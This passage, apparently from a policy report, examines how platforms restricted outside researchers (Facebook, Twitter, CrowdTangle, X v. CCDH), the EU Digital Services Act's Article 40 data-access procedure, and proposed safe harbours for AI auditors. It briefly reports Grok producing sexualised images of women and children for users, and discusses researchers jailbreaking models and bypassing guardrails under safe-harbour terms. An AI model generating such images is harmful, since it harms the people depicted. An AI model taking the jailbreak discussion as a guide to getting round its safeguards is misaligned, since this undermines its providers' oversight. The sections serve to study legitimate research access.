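Closing the researchers' accounts also did little to address Facebook's complaint, because it did not remove the extension from anyone's browser. The extension was still available afterwards, and its listing in Mozilla's add-on store shows an update in November 2022. So the collection that Facebook called a privacy breach could continue, while the researchers lost access to data that Facebook had already judged safe to share. According to Gordon, they had used that access to find flaws in the Ad Library, Facebook's public archive of advertising, and to study whether Facebook amplified partisan misinformation. *Facebook, NYU, and the “risks” of public interest research*, a Tech Policy Press article whose author had discussed the issue with Facebook employees for years, concluded that the company also weighed what such research might do to its reputation and finances. That seems the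 most likely explanation, although Facebook may have been worried about privacy as well.

The substitute data Facebook offered also gave outsiders no way to check whether the company's data was right, although a company can often supply more data than outsiders can collect. A month after the ban, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to other researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian academic, had noticed that the dataset did not match a report Facebook had published separately.

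Laura Edelson, one of the team's leaders, said the ban badly hampered their work. Mozilla (2021) thought it would also discourage others. Nobody appears to have measured that wider effect, but another project closed the same summer. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, had recruited about 1,500 volunteers to record what Instagram showed them, and its results suggested that Instagram favoured pictures of people showing bare skin. Facebook, which owns Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms and warned of "more formal engagement". AlgorithmWatch took this as a legal threat, ended the project in July 2021 and deleted the data. Facebook said it had never intended to sue.

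### The end of free access to Twitter

Twitter used to be the easiest large platform to study. Its API gave researchers free access to public posts, and Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter* (2023) credits that access with thousands of papers. Approved academics could collect about 10 million tweets a month. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end.

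Twitter told researchers by email that the change was part of an overhaul of its API, according to Sheila Dang of Reuters. Musk publicly gave a more specific reason, that scammers and propagandists were using free access to run large numbers of bots. He thought a fee of around $100 a month, with identity checks, would drive them out. This is a decent argument for charging anonymous developers whose software posts automatically. It does not apply to academics, who mostly read tweets and already had to apply for access and describe their projects.

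The prices Twitter announced on 29 March were not close to $100 either. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a group that campaigns for access, responded with a protest letter, which Nieman Lab (2023) published. The Coalition wrote that the most expensive tier offered a fifth as many tweets as one existing form of access, for about 400 times the price (Common Dreams, 2023). That is about 2,000 times as much per tweet. The Coalition said that researchers could no longer afford to study even the 535 members of the US Congress.

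The first estimates of how much research this would stop were forecasts. In February the Coalition warned that the change would disrupt thousands of projects, in a letter supported by more than 83 organisations and 450 individuals, according to the Knight Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research Urges Twitter to Keep API Free*. In April it had firmer evidence from a questionnaire in which researchers listed over 250 projects at risk. The Coalition also expected at least 76 long-term efforts to end, including dashboards and software that other researchers relied on.

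The best count comes from a September survey of 167 academic and civil society researchers, which the Coalition ran at Reuters' request. The Japan Times (2023), in its version of Dang's story, reported that researchers had by then cancelled, suspended or changed more than 100 studies. That was about 60% of the projects in the survey. Some researchers said they could no longer trace false stories as they spread during Hamas' attack on Israel and the Israeli air strikes on Gaza.

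The survey reached only 167 people, so the true total is almost certainly higher than 100. But the 60% figure is probably too high for Twitter research as a whole, because people who had lost a project had more reason to answer. The survey also counts a study that moved to another platform the same as an abandoned one, though the loss is smaller. Even with these faults, the survey is better than anything available about AI.

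Publication counts would have understated the damage, at least at first. According to a scholar's notes on *RIP Twitter API*, a study of research that used the service, much of the work published in 2024 still drew on data collected before the shutdown. AI auditors can rely less on stored data, because answers saved from last year's chatbot reveal little about the one people use today, whereas old tweets remain good evidence about an old election.

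### Meta's closure of CrowdTangle

CrowdTangle showed which public posts on Facebook and Instagram got the most likes, comments and shares. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free for newsrooms and researchers. The tool became awkward for the company in 2020, when a *New York Times* reporter used it to publish daily lists of the most popular links on Facebook, which right-wing commentators often dominated. Facebook reasonably replied that a post can draw many comments without reaching many people. By 2021, Mozilla was complaining that Facebook had sidelined the tool.

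In March 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. Meta said it wanted to focus on a replacement, the Meta Content Library, designed to meet new transparency laws while protecting privacy. Researchers protested, and the European Commission took up the closure under the EU's Digital Services Act, but Meta closed CrowdTangle on schedule.

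CrowdTangle's replacement was better in some ways. It showed how many times people had seen a post, which answered Facebook's old objection to the lists, and it included the text of comments. But users had to apply through the University of Michigan and analyse most of the data inside a controlled computing environment. Only people at academic or non-profit institutions could apply, so reporters at commercial newsrooms lost CrowdTangle and couldn't use its replacement.

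Privacy is a sound reason to restrict access to private individuals' comments, but it does little to justify denying newspapers a list of politicians' most popular posts, which CrowdTangle had supplied for years. Meta could have restricted the new data and kept CrowdTangle running. Closing it reduced scrutiny by journalists most, even as some academics gained richer data than before.

### X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

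On 31 July 2023, Musk's company X Corp., formerly Twitter, Inc., also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published unflattering reports about hate speech on the platform.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting CCDH Motion to Dismiss and Strike* (2024) describes how CCDH used a scraping tool to collect tweets for a report on ten accounts that Musk had reinstated, although it had accepted terms that forbade scraping without consent. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another organisation's login to Brandwatch, a paid service that analyses posts under licence from X. That accusation is more serious than scraping public pages, and it would make CCDH a questionable example for auditors to follow even if its findings were correct.

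X's lawyer said at a hearing that the case was about users' privacy, according to Courthouse News' *Judge dumps X data scraping suit against hate speech monitor*. The sums X claimed suggest it was more concerned about lost revenue. X put the cost of investigating the access at just over $5,000, the usual threshold for an anti-hacking claim. It put its lost revenue, mostly from advertising, at tens of millions of dollars, and said at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications.

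Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's suit on 25 March 2024 and wrote, "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech." He noted that X had not sued for defamation, which would have made the accuracy of the reports an issue in the case. Engadget's *Judge dismisses X's lawsuit against anti-hate group* reports that Breyer thought that if X had spent money in response to the scraping, it did so because of the damage to its image. He relied on a California law that lets defendants quickly defeat suits aimed at public debate. The ruling doesn't give researchers a right to scrape, and not every state has such a law.

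X appealed, arguing that its claims concerned "data security", according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and has not yet ruled, according to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges sounded doubtful of X's case. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one judge questioned whether X could claim damages for breach of contract, and another whether the non-profits could be held liable for publishing true information. Even if CCDH wins, the case will have lasted more than three years.

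The suit may also have frightened people it did not name. Two months after X sued, most researchers in the Coalition's survey feared that X would sue them too. Nobody had asked the same question before the suit, so the survey cannot show how much of this fear the suit caused.

Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who breaks the terms and views more than a million posts in a day. X might therefore not have to prove its losses from scraping, although a court can refuse to enforce a sum that it regards as a penalty. The clause would probably not have applied to a study of ten accounts, but it would apply to many larger studies. An AI provider that struggled to prove its losses from distillation could adopt a similar clause, which would also cover auditors unless the provider wrote in an exception.

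### How far the comparison with AI holds

Studying a chatbot raises few privacy concerns. A study of Facebook or Twitter collects what people wrote, often without their knowledge, while the hypothetical university audit of names collects a chatbot's answers about fictional tenants and nurses. A provider that blocked the audit on privacy grounds would have a much weaker case than Facebook had. However, models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data, and studies that ask volunteers to donate their real conversations raise many of the same privacy concerns as social media research.

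AI providers have a reason to restrict researchers that Facebook lacked in 2021, because rivals can train on their outputs. This concern is harder to address than privacy. An auditor can protect the people in a dataset by removing names, but a model's answers remain useful for training however carefully the auditor handles them. The difference has narrowed a little, since social media platforms now worry about copying too. In July 2023, Musk limited how many Twitter posts people could read in a day and blamed companies that were scraping the site to train AI.

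AI providers also have a commercial reason to keep their APIs open. Anthropic and OpenAI sell API access as a product, whereas Twitter made most of its money from advertising and lost little by pricing researchers out. If each of the 20,000 prompts in the name audit contained 200 tokens, the input would cost $40 at Claude Fable 5's launch price, and the answers would cost extra. An increase like Twitter's, to 2,000 times as much per item, would raise the $40 to $80,000. A provider that did this to everyone would lose its customers, so price is a smaller risk to AI auditors than the provider singling out particular accounts or kinds of request.

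The platform cases show the value of comparing a restriction with the reason for it. Facebook could have asked the NYU team to stop collecting the particular fields it objected to, and Twitter could have charged accounts that posted automatically. Both chose broader measures, and the extra breadth mostly protected them from scrutiny. In AI, a ban on training a rival chatbot with Claude's answers closely matches the fear of copying. A rule that stops a reporter from using a script to ask the ChatGPT app 1,000 questions about pay rises does little to address that fear, because the answers would be almost useless to a rival.

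The Cambridge Analytica case also supports the providers, because Kogan held a genuine academic post at a university and checking his credentials would not have exposed the problem. An exemption from anti-distillation terms for anyone with a university address would have the same weakness. The provider would also need some control over what happens to the answers, or a limit on how many it gives out, which is easier to enforce. With a limit of 20,000 answers, someone abusing the exemption would get less than a seventh of what Anthropic says DeepSeek took in the smallest campaign Anthropic disclosed in February, and an honest group could still finish the name audit.

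There is also reason to be wary of voluntary access. *Tobacco giants don't get to decide who does research on smoking* reports that Bill Foster, who chaired a congressional hearing on the NYU case, said researchers saw only what companies wanted them to see and that "access can be cut off at any time". Researchers had free access to Twitter and CrowdTangle for years, then lost it within months of an announcement. The research credits and evaluator pilots that AI companies offer today depend on the same kind of goodwill. An evaluator working inside a company may also see far more than an outsider but still be unable to confirm that the public gets the same product, much as the NYU team could not have used Facebook's data to check Facebook.

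Twitter's rules changed on a known date, so the Coalition could try to measure researchers' losses by asking what had happened to projects already under way. AI companies have had restrictive terms almost from the start, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Anthropic may have accidentally created a small exception. In some of its models, the check that rejects edited conversations applies only to API accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Researchers could survey auditors who opened accounts in the weeks before and after that date and ask whether they had to redesign or drop an experiment. This survey would cover only one narrow kind of test, and Anthropic could end the comparison at any time by extending the check to older accounts.

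## The European right of access to platform data under DSA Article 40

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives qualified researchers a legal right to data from the largest online services, including some that is not public. Before the Act, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, independent researchers either depended on the platforms' cooperation or worked in a legal grey zone, where they risked retaliation.

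The right applies only to very large online platforms and search engines, meaning services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT was designated on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers have therefore not yet been able to use Article 40 against OpenAI, but they have been using it against social media companies for more than a year.

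### Public and non-public data

The law has separate rules for data that anyone can see and data that only the company holds. Article 40(12), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, covers data that is publicly accessible in a service's online interface, such as public posts. The company must provide it "without undue delay", and in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the company, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. They can work for a non-profit instead of a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it.

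Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as internal test results or records of what users saw. Only vetted researchers, whom a national regulator has approved for a particular project, can get this data. They must meet all the conditions for public data and belong to a research organisation, which in EU law means a university, a research institute or another body that mainly does scientific research, usually without making a profit. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge. They don't need to be based in the EU.

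Both rights cover only research on "systemic risks" in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's mental well-being among these risks. The hypothetical university audit of names should qualify, because discrimination is a human rights issue. A comparison of how well two chatbots write code probably would not.

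### One application, step by step

Suppose a Dutch university group wants to know whether ChatGPT sends voters to unreliable websites before an election. The group asks OpenAI for the number of election questions from each EU country, the websites ChatGPT cited, and the results of any experiments OpenAI ran before changing how ChatGPT chooses sources.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the procedure and took effect on 29 October 2025. Its examples of data that researchers may request include tests of new features and logs of changes to moderation systems, so the group's request is plausible.

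The group applies through the Commission's online portal. Each member state has a digital services coordinator that supervises the Act, and the coordinator in the country where the company has its European base decides on the application. For OpenAI, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The group may instead apply to the Dutch coordinator, which can only make an initial assessment and pass the application on. Ireland was already responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services in September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025).

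In their application, the researchers must prove that they work for the university, name their funders, describe the data, and explain why the project needs it and how they will keep it safe. If any of the data is personal, they must also give a legal basis for using it and assess the risks to the people concerned.

The Irish regulator then has 80 working days either to tell the group why its application failed or to send OpenAI a "reasoned request", which is a binding demand for the data. The request sets the conditions of access and the dates when it begins and ends. The regulator also publishes a summary. It can extend the deadline if it explains the delay and sets a new date.

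OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that handing it over would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. Either way, it must propose another form of access or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide.

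If OpenAI still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation. The two sides then have 20 working days to appoint a mediator and start, and the mediation can last at most 40. The regulator can refuse to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands. When every stage takes its full time, the procedure lasts:

80 + 5 + 20 + 40 = 145 working days, plus 30 calendar days, or about 33 weeks

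A group that applied on 4 January 2027 could therefore still be waiting in late August, not counting any extension, the time OpenAI gets to prepare the data, or any court case. The Irish law firm Matheson says in its note *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that a company that thinks the researchers are entitled to nothing may need to appeal in Ireland as soon as it receives the reasoned request.

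When OpenAI delivers the data, it must include whatever the group needs to understand it, such as codebooks and records of changes. It may not add its own rules about storage, deletion or standard analytical tools if these would hinder the research, unless the regulator included them in the request. This differs greatly from an ordinary account, where the provider writes the output-use terms and the auditor can only accept them or go elsewhere.

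### How the law handles trade secrets

OpenAI would have a stronger objection if the group asked for full conversations with the hidden reasoning traces. The traces could show why ChatGPT trusted a bad website, but they are also what distillers most want.

The regulator would then have to consider whether OpenAI had substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access would prevent it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, possibly by requiring stricter security, but not a ground for automatic refusal.

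The obvious compromise is a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where researchers can analyse the data but not take it away. Its operator must give each researcher an individual login and keep access logs. This suits the distillation problem because a distiller needs to take away the traces in bulk, while an auditor can usually take away only totals and a few short examples. It also relies less on trust than an exemption for anyone with a university address.

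| Question | Who decides | On what grounds | With what safeguards | At whose cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a researcher have public data? | The company, under Commission supervision | Systemic-risk research, independence, need, data security | Only data already public | Article 40 does not say |
| May a researcher have non-public data? | Coordinator in the company's home country | The same, plus a research organisation and free publication | Disclosed funding, security plan, approval for one project | Researchers prepare the application |
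| In what form? | The same coordinator | Sensitivity of the data, trade secrets, aims of the research | Secure environment, non-disclosure agreement, access logs | The delegated act does not say |
| Can the company object? | The same coordinator | No access to the data, or significant risk to security or secrets | Company must propose an alternative | Company pays for any mediation |
| Can access end early? | The same coordinator | Researcher no longer meets the conditions | Researcher may respond first | Not specified |

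It is unclear who pays for the secure environment, and this could matter a good deal for AI. The system must have enough computing power for the project, and a group that uses another model to read and grade a million conversations needs far more than one that counts posts. If the researchers have to pay, a small university could get access to data it cannot afford to analyse.

The table also shows that a vetted researcher is much better protected than an ordinary customer, whose account the provider can close on its own judgment. Under Article 40, the company can complain about a researcher, but only the regulator can withdraw approval, and it must hear the researcher first. This protection covers the data in the reasoned request, but not the researcher's ChatGPT account.

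### What researchers have obtained so far

The route to non-public data has produced very little. National coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Some applications concerned AI features. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe in *If at first you don't succeed* how a coordinator rejected their application. Matheson also mentions a reported rejection by the Irish regulator, possibly the same one, and says the regulator had not yet issued a reasoned request.

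None of the applications had succeeded by mid-September. Bruns (2026) reports this in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, citing a talk in Hamburg by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Even an application filed on 19 May should have had an answer by about 10 September. For many of the 49 applications, the coordinators must therefore have extended the deadline, missed it or rejected the application. Extensions seem the most likely explanation for most of them, since Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with the researchers before considering approval.

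Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) seem to contradict Weller in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, where they write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results. But AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin group that ended its Instagram project under pressure from Facebook in 2021, announced only that it was *requesting* Google's data to find out whether the AI answers draw readers away from news sites. Its application is probably among those still pending.

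Researchers have had more success with public data, though results vary widely by company. TikTok has approved about three quarters of the applications it received, while X has rejected about the same share.

The Commission has also enforced this part of the law. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, as Polydorou (2025) notes in *Commission to investigate Google's AI practices*. This was the first fine under the Act, and it was only partly for obstructing researchers. The Commission also objected to X's paid blue check marks and its archive of advertisements. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. AliExpress avoided a fine by making binding commitments.

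In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's procedures for requesting public data were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Companies can still respond to preliminary findings, so these are weaker evidence than the decision against X. But they suggest that a high approval rate like TikTok's does not guarantee that the data is complete or reliable.

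Researchers have also sued for access in Germany. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data about the upcoming German election. The court later lifted the order on procedural grounds. A year after the first order, a higher Berlin court told X to give the same group data about Hungary's election. These cases show that courts can act within weeks when an election is close, faster than the vetting procedure allows. But the EU's own courts have not settled whether individuals can enforce the Act, according to Peers, so researchers elsewhere cannot count on the same result.

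### Whether Article 40 overrides a ban on scraping

In the Commission's view, a company cannot use its own terms to deny access to researchers who meet the conditions of Article 40. One of its complaints against X was that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping.

This still falls short of a general right to scrape. Article 40(12) requires companies to provide access but does not mention scraping, so a company could argue that a good enough API meets its duty. It also doesn't help researchers who have a commercial sponsor or whose subject is unrelated to systemic risks. If a company closes a researcher's account, the researcher can complain to the authorities but may have no quick way to get it back, because private enforcement remains uncertain. Applying for access first and keeping any refusal as evidence would be much safer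 than scraping and invoking Article 40 afterwards.

The rules are clearer for non-public data. The delegated act prevents the company from adding contractual limits that would hinder the research and lets the coordinator decide which limits are justified.

### ChatGPT, Grok and the other assistants

ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot that the Commission has designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Act has no category for AI assistants, so the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, over three times the threshold. Stanciuc gives the compliance deadline as the end of November, but the four months the Commission allows run to January.

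Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear how far the designation covers those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare the decision with the designation of Snapchat, which applied to its social network but not its messaging. But the Act also requires companies to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one.

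The distinction would make little sense to a user, who types every question into the same box. In the Dutch group's study, ChatGPT might answer one question about polling stations by citing an official website and another without searching, giving the wrong date. If researchers could see only the answers that involved a search, they would miss the cases where ChatGPT should have searched and didn't. That is a good practical reason to include the chat function, but OpenAI could dispute it.

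OpenAI could also challenge the designation itself, but Zalando and Amazon both lost such challenges in the EU's General Court and have appealed. The same court rejected a challenge from the pornography site Stripchat in October 2026. OpenAI's own transparency reports, which have treated ChatGPT as a search engine under the Act since 2024, would also make a challenge harder.

By mid-October the Commission had designated no other assistant in its own right. Claude and the separate Gemini app are therefore outside Article 40, whatever their importance. Google Search is inside, which is why AlgorithmWatch could ask about AI Overviews. (The EU's AI Act, a separate law, regulates AI models more directly.)

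Grok, xAI's chatbot, is partly covered because it operates inside X, a designated platform. X's duties extend to the algorithmic systems in its service, so it has to assess the risks of Grok there even though Grok itself is not designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done so. Users had been asking Grok for sexualised images of women and children, and *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20,000 images in the weeks after 25 December 2025.

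Grok is also unusually easy to observe on X. When someone asks Grok a question in a public thread, its reply is a public post, which Article 40(12) should cover. An auditor could therefore collect thousands of Grok's answers to real people without prompting it. These answers would not be a fair sample of its private conversations, since people probably ask different things in public. The right of access would not cover Grok's standalone app or xAI's API, because they are outside X.

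### What an auditor of ChatGPT could and could not get

Vetted access would be most valuable for questions that no outsider can answer by prompting. An auditor can measure how ChatGPT replies to an invented user in distress, but only OpenAI knows how many real users write such messages, how the replies vary between countries, and how often a safety filter activates. A vetted researcher could request this information. They could also request the record of changes to the app, which would have helped Wang and colleagues check the model versions in their comparison.

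The researcher could also ask how often OpenAI's filters wrongly block legitimate prompts, a figure that OpenAI appears not to have published. The researcher would need to link the data request to a systemic risk. That link would be fairly easy to argue for a filter that blocks health questions, and harder for one that blocks attempts to extract reasoning.

OpenAI, which began selling advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe in 2026, will also have to publish an archive of them. Anyone will be able to study the archive without being vetted, but outsiders will need to check it for gaps, as the NYU team did with Facebook's.

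Article 40(4) is a right to data that the company already has, so it does not give an auditor the freedom to query a model. Logs are a poor substitute for the university audit of names because real users called Mohammed and Emma do not send ChatGPT identical questions about their deposits. A difference in the answers could come from the questions and not the names. To rule that out, the group needs to run its own prompts.

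The group also could not use Article 40 to compare its five models. Researchers must apply separately for each company's data, and most AI companies have no designated assistant. Each provider's ordinary contract would still govern the group's own prompts. Davidson and colleagues compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and found that they varied widely in how specific they were. All five companies prohibited "platform abuse", which often included getting past a model's guardrails. A vetted researcher who jailbroke ChatGPT to check a finding from its logs could still break OpenAI's terms.

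The right to public data might offer a way around this. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, but it is unclear what that includes. Most conversations are private. A researcher could argue that ChatGPT's answers are public, like Google's search results, because anyone can ask a question and get an answer. OpenAI could reply that an answer does not exist until someone asks for it, so there is no data to share.

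*Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the delegated act defines "data", so the wording does not settle the question. The researcher's argument looks reasonable for a search engine, whose whole product is a response to a query. If it succeeded, OpenAI could not apply its ban on automatically extracting outputs to eligible researchers who study systemic risks. That would help independent auditing in Europe more than access to logs would, and it would benefit non-profits as well as universities. But this reading of the law would be new, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to fight it, because a distiller with a friendly academic partner would also want a right to collect answers by script. Limiting the number of queries would reduce that danger.

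Auditors will need to run their own tests even if vetted access works perfectly, because the data comes from the company under investigation and may be incomplete, like the dataset Facebook once gave researchers. The delegated act bars companies from restricting researchers' tools, partly so that researchers can combine the data with other sources. Weller also recommends using it alongside scraping, APIs and data donated by users. An auditor could then check whether ChatGPT's answers to test prompts resemble those in the logs that OpenAI supplied.

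### Complaints about the system

The delay is the most serious complaint, and it does more harm to research on AI models. A social media dataset about an election is still useful a year later, but OpenAI may have replaced a model by the time a contested application to study it succeeds. Defenders can fairly reply that the procedure is new and that the first decisions will make later ones easier. Matheson stresses how hard the judgments are, since a regulator must assess security, trade secrets, data protection and the science together. But almost eleven months after the delegated act took effect, no researcher had received non-public data under the law, so it cannot yet count as a working alternative to an API account.

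Some of the application requirements could also be unnecessary for research on AI. Applicants need data management plans, assessments of the risk to personal data, and security that meets international standards. These precautions are sensible for requests involving people's browsing histories, but they seem excessive when a researcher wants only the monthly rate at which a filter blocks medical questions, which contains no personal data. The delegated act lets coordinators match the conditions to the sensitivity of the data, so they could already offer a shorter procedure for aggregate figures.

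Journalists get little from the system. Reporters at commercial newspapers cannot get vetted access because they do not belong to a research organisation. A newspaper that sells subscriptions may also struggle to show the independence from commercial interests required for access to public data. Meta's closure of CrowdTangle also hurt reporters most. Non-public data can expose private people, and most newsrooms lack the ethics boards and secure computers that universities have. This is a good reason not to give reporters users' conversations, but it does not explain why they should have a weaker claim than academics to data that is already public. A newspaper can work with a university, but the academics then decide whether to spend eight months on paperwork for the story.

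Researchers must also request data without knowing what exists. Companies have to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these underdeveloped and highly superficial. According to Annabell, companies also tend to interpret "data" as aggregated, anonymised and predefined sets of numbers, which suits some disciplines much better than others. Under the delegated act, the catalogues need not be complete and do not limit what researchers can request. This partly addresses the problem, but researchers outside OpenAI, for example, still have to guess which ChatGPT records the company keeps.

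Researchers may also have difficulty getting data that is available elsewhere, because the coordinator must then check that they have a good reason to request it from the company. OpenAI could object to a request for records of ChatGPT's answers by pointing out that anyone can buy API access and generate new ones. The researcher could reasonably answer that the API is an unreliable substitute, since Wang and colleagues showed that it can give different results from the app. The delegated act accepts poor or unreliable data from other sources as a justification.

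The procedure also gives companies more chances to object than it gives researchers. OpenAI could ask for an amendment, then for mediation, and could go to court at any point. A researcher whose application fails receives an explanation, but the delegated act provides no mediation for rejected applicants. They would have to submit a new application or sue under national law. Companies need some protection because a mistaken disclosure of trade secrets can't be undone. A rejected researcher can reapply, though a doctoral student with a three-year contract may not have time.

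## Safe harbours, access programmes and required audits

Article 40 may give academics access to some of OpenAI's records, but it is unsettled whether it lets researchers query ChatGPT by script. An auditor who wants to do that without losing the account needs either the provider's permission or a law that limits the provider's freedom to refuse. Some ways of arranging this would help distillers much more than others.

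| Arrangement | Who qualifies | What it lifts | Who decides | How a distiller might abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal safe harbour | Anyone who follows the disclosure rules | The threat of a lawsuit | A court, unless the provider reserves the decision | Call the harvesting research |
| Technical safe harbour | The same people, or projects that a trusted body approves | Account closure | The provider, a university or an appeals panel | Work through a real or invented research group |
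| Access programme | Mostly academics | Cost, and any clause the provider expressly waives | The provider | Open accounts with false academic credentials |
| Contracted evaluation | Organisations the provider chooses | Some secrecy, and sometimes safeguards | The provider | Recruit an evaluator's employee |
| Audit required by law | Auditors who meet the legal standard | Secrecy about the matters under audit | Lawmakers set the duty, and the developer usually picks the auditor | Recruit an auditor's employee |
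| Research-use addendum | Any customer who accepts its conditions | Bans on automation and some training | The provider, within agreed limits | Sign up repeatedly under different names |

### Promises not to sue or suspend

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary promises in 2024. The first is a legal safe harbour, in which the provider promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone whose good-faith research follows its published disclosure rules. The provider also treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims about circumventing access controls, and waives any term that would prohibit the research. If someone else sues the researcher, the provider makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

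In return, researchers agree to test only the systems the provider lists, avoid disrupting the service, stay away from other people's data and report flaws promptly. They also agree to keep the details of a flaw confidential for a set period, usually 90 days. This gives the provider time to fix a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon. The delay makes much less sense for a finding that a chatbot encourages Emma more than Mohammed to ask for a raise, since no attacker could use it and a newspaper may not want to hold the story for three months.

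This protection depends on what people do rather than who they are, so a freelance journalist could claim it as easily as a professor. Longpre and colleagues argue that it would not help malicious users, who would lose the protection by breaking the rules. However, their list of researchers' duties, which they present as a minimum, does not mention training a model on the answers. Any provider worried about distillation would want to add a ban on this.

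Providers would give up very little by offering a legal safe harbour. No developer appears to have sued anyone for distillation, so a distiller would gain almost nothing from a promise not to sue. An auditor would also gain less than it first seems, because the provider could still close the account and cannot promise immunity from criminal law. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers. Longpre and colleagues want governments to give similar guidance to people who test whether a model will produce illegal material.

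The second promise, a technical safe harbour, deals with account closures. The provider makes "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and does not restrict research merely because the results might hurt the company. It also offers independent review of research proposals, a transparent process for appealing suspensions, and reinstatement for researchers it has wrongly penalised.

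Telling researchers from other users is difficult, and Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do it. In the first, a university, public body or non-profit reviews projects in advance and gives researchers access through its own API keys. The provider can trace misuse to those keys, and the institution is responsible for it. Longpre and colleagues propose starting with the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme through which AI companies already donate credits. In the second, researchers use ordinary accounts and appeal if the provider suspends their access.

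Advance review would reassure providers more than an appeal would, but it makes the university liable for its researchers' conduct, which will not make its lawyers more willing to approve audits. It also lets the provider identify auditors' requests, so it could give them better answers. An appeal keeps the auditor anonymous until a problem arises, but by then the study has stopped, and the provider may change the model before the auditor can resume.

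In 2025 Longpre and a larger group extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and shared infrastructure to send each report to every company it affects. Sharing reports is useful because a trick that works on one model often works on others. A standard report also gives an honest tester something to show a provider that suspects distillation. By itself, though, it is weak evidence of honesty, since a distiller could have a language model write plausible flaw reports with almost no effort.

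### What providers have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the 2024 proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope remained ambiguous. At that time Anthropic and Meta limited their safe harbours to conventional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Both also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so researchers couldn't rely much on the protection.

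HackerOne's 2026 *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is the most complete safe-harbour text that companies can adopt ready-made. HackerOne runs programmes through which companies reward people for reporting security flaws. A company that adopts the statement exempts good-faith AI research from "any relevant restriction" in its terms of service or acceptable use policy that might interfere with the research. The company also promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections.

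The exemption is broad enough to apply to output-use terms, including a ban on automated collection. It covers tests for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" if researchers report their work to the company and use it mainly to make the system or its users safer. The hypothetical university audit of names should qualify, because unequal advice is an unintended outcome. A ranking of chatbots by the quality of their code probably would not, so the statement protects safety research better than consumer journalism.

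HackerOne's examples of conduct that may fall outside the protection include reverse engineering, training or otherwise duplicating a system to create a competing product or service. This is a sensible boundary. An auditor could train a private classifier to grade answers, but a company could not use the safe harbour to build a rival chatbot. The case is less clear for an academic who trains a student model only to compare its refusals with the teacher's, and HackerOne advises people to ask first when in doubt.

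The text does not expressly promise to keep the researcher's account open. If the provider has waived a clause, closing an account for breaching it would be hard to justify, but some terms let a provider close accounts without stating a reason. The text also covers only the adopting company's own systems. If a researcher used Claude through another company's cloud service, a promise from Anthropic would not bind the cloud company.

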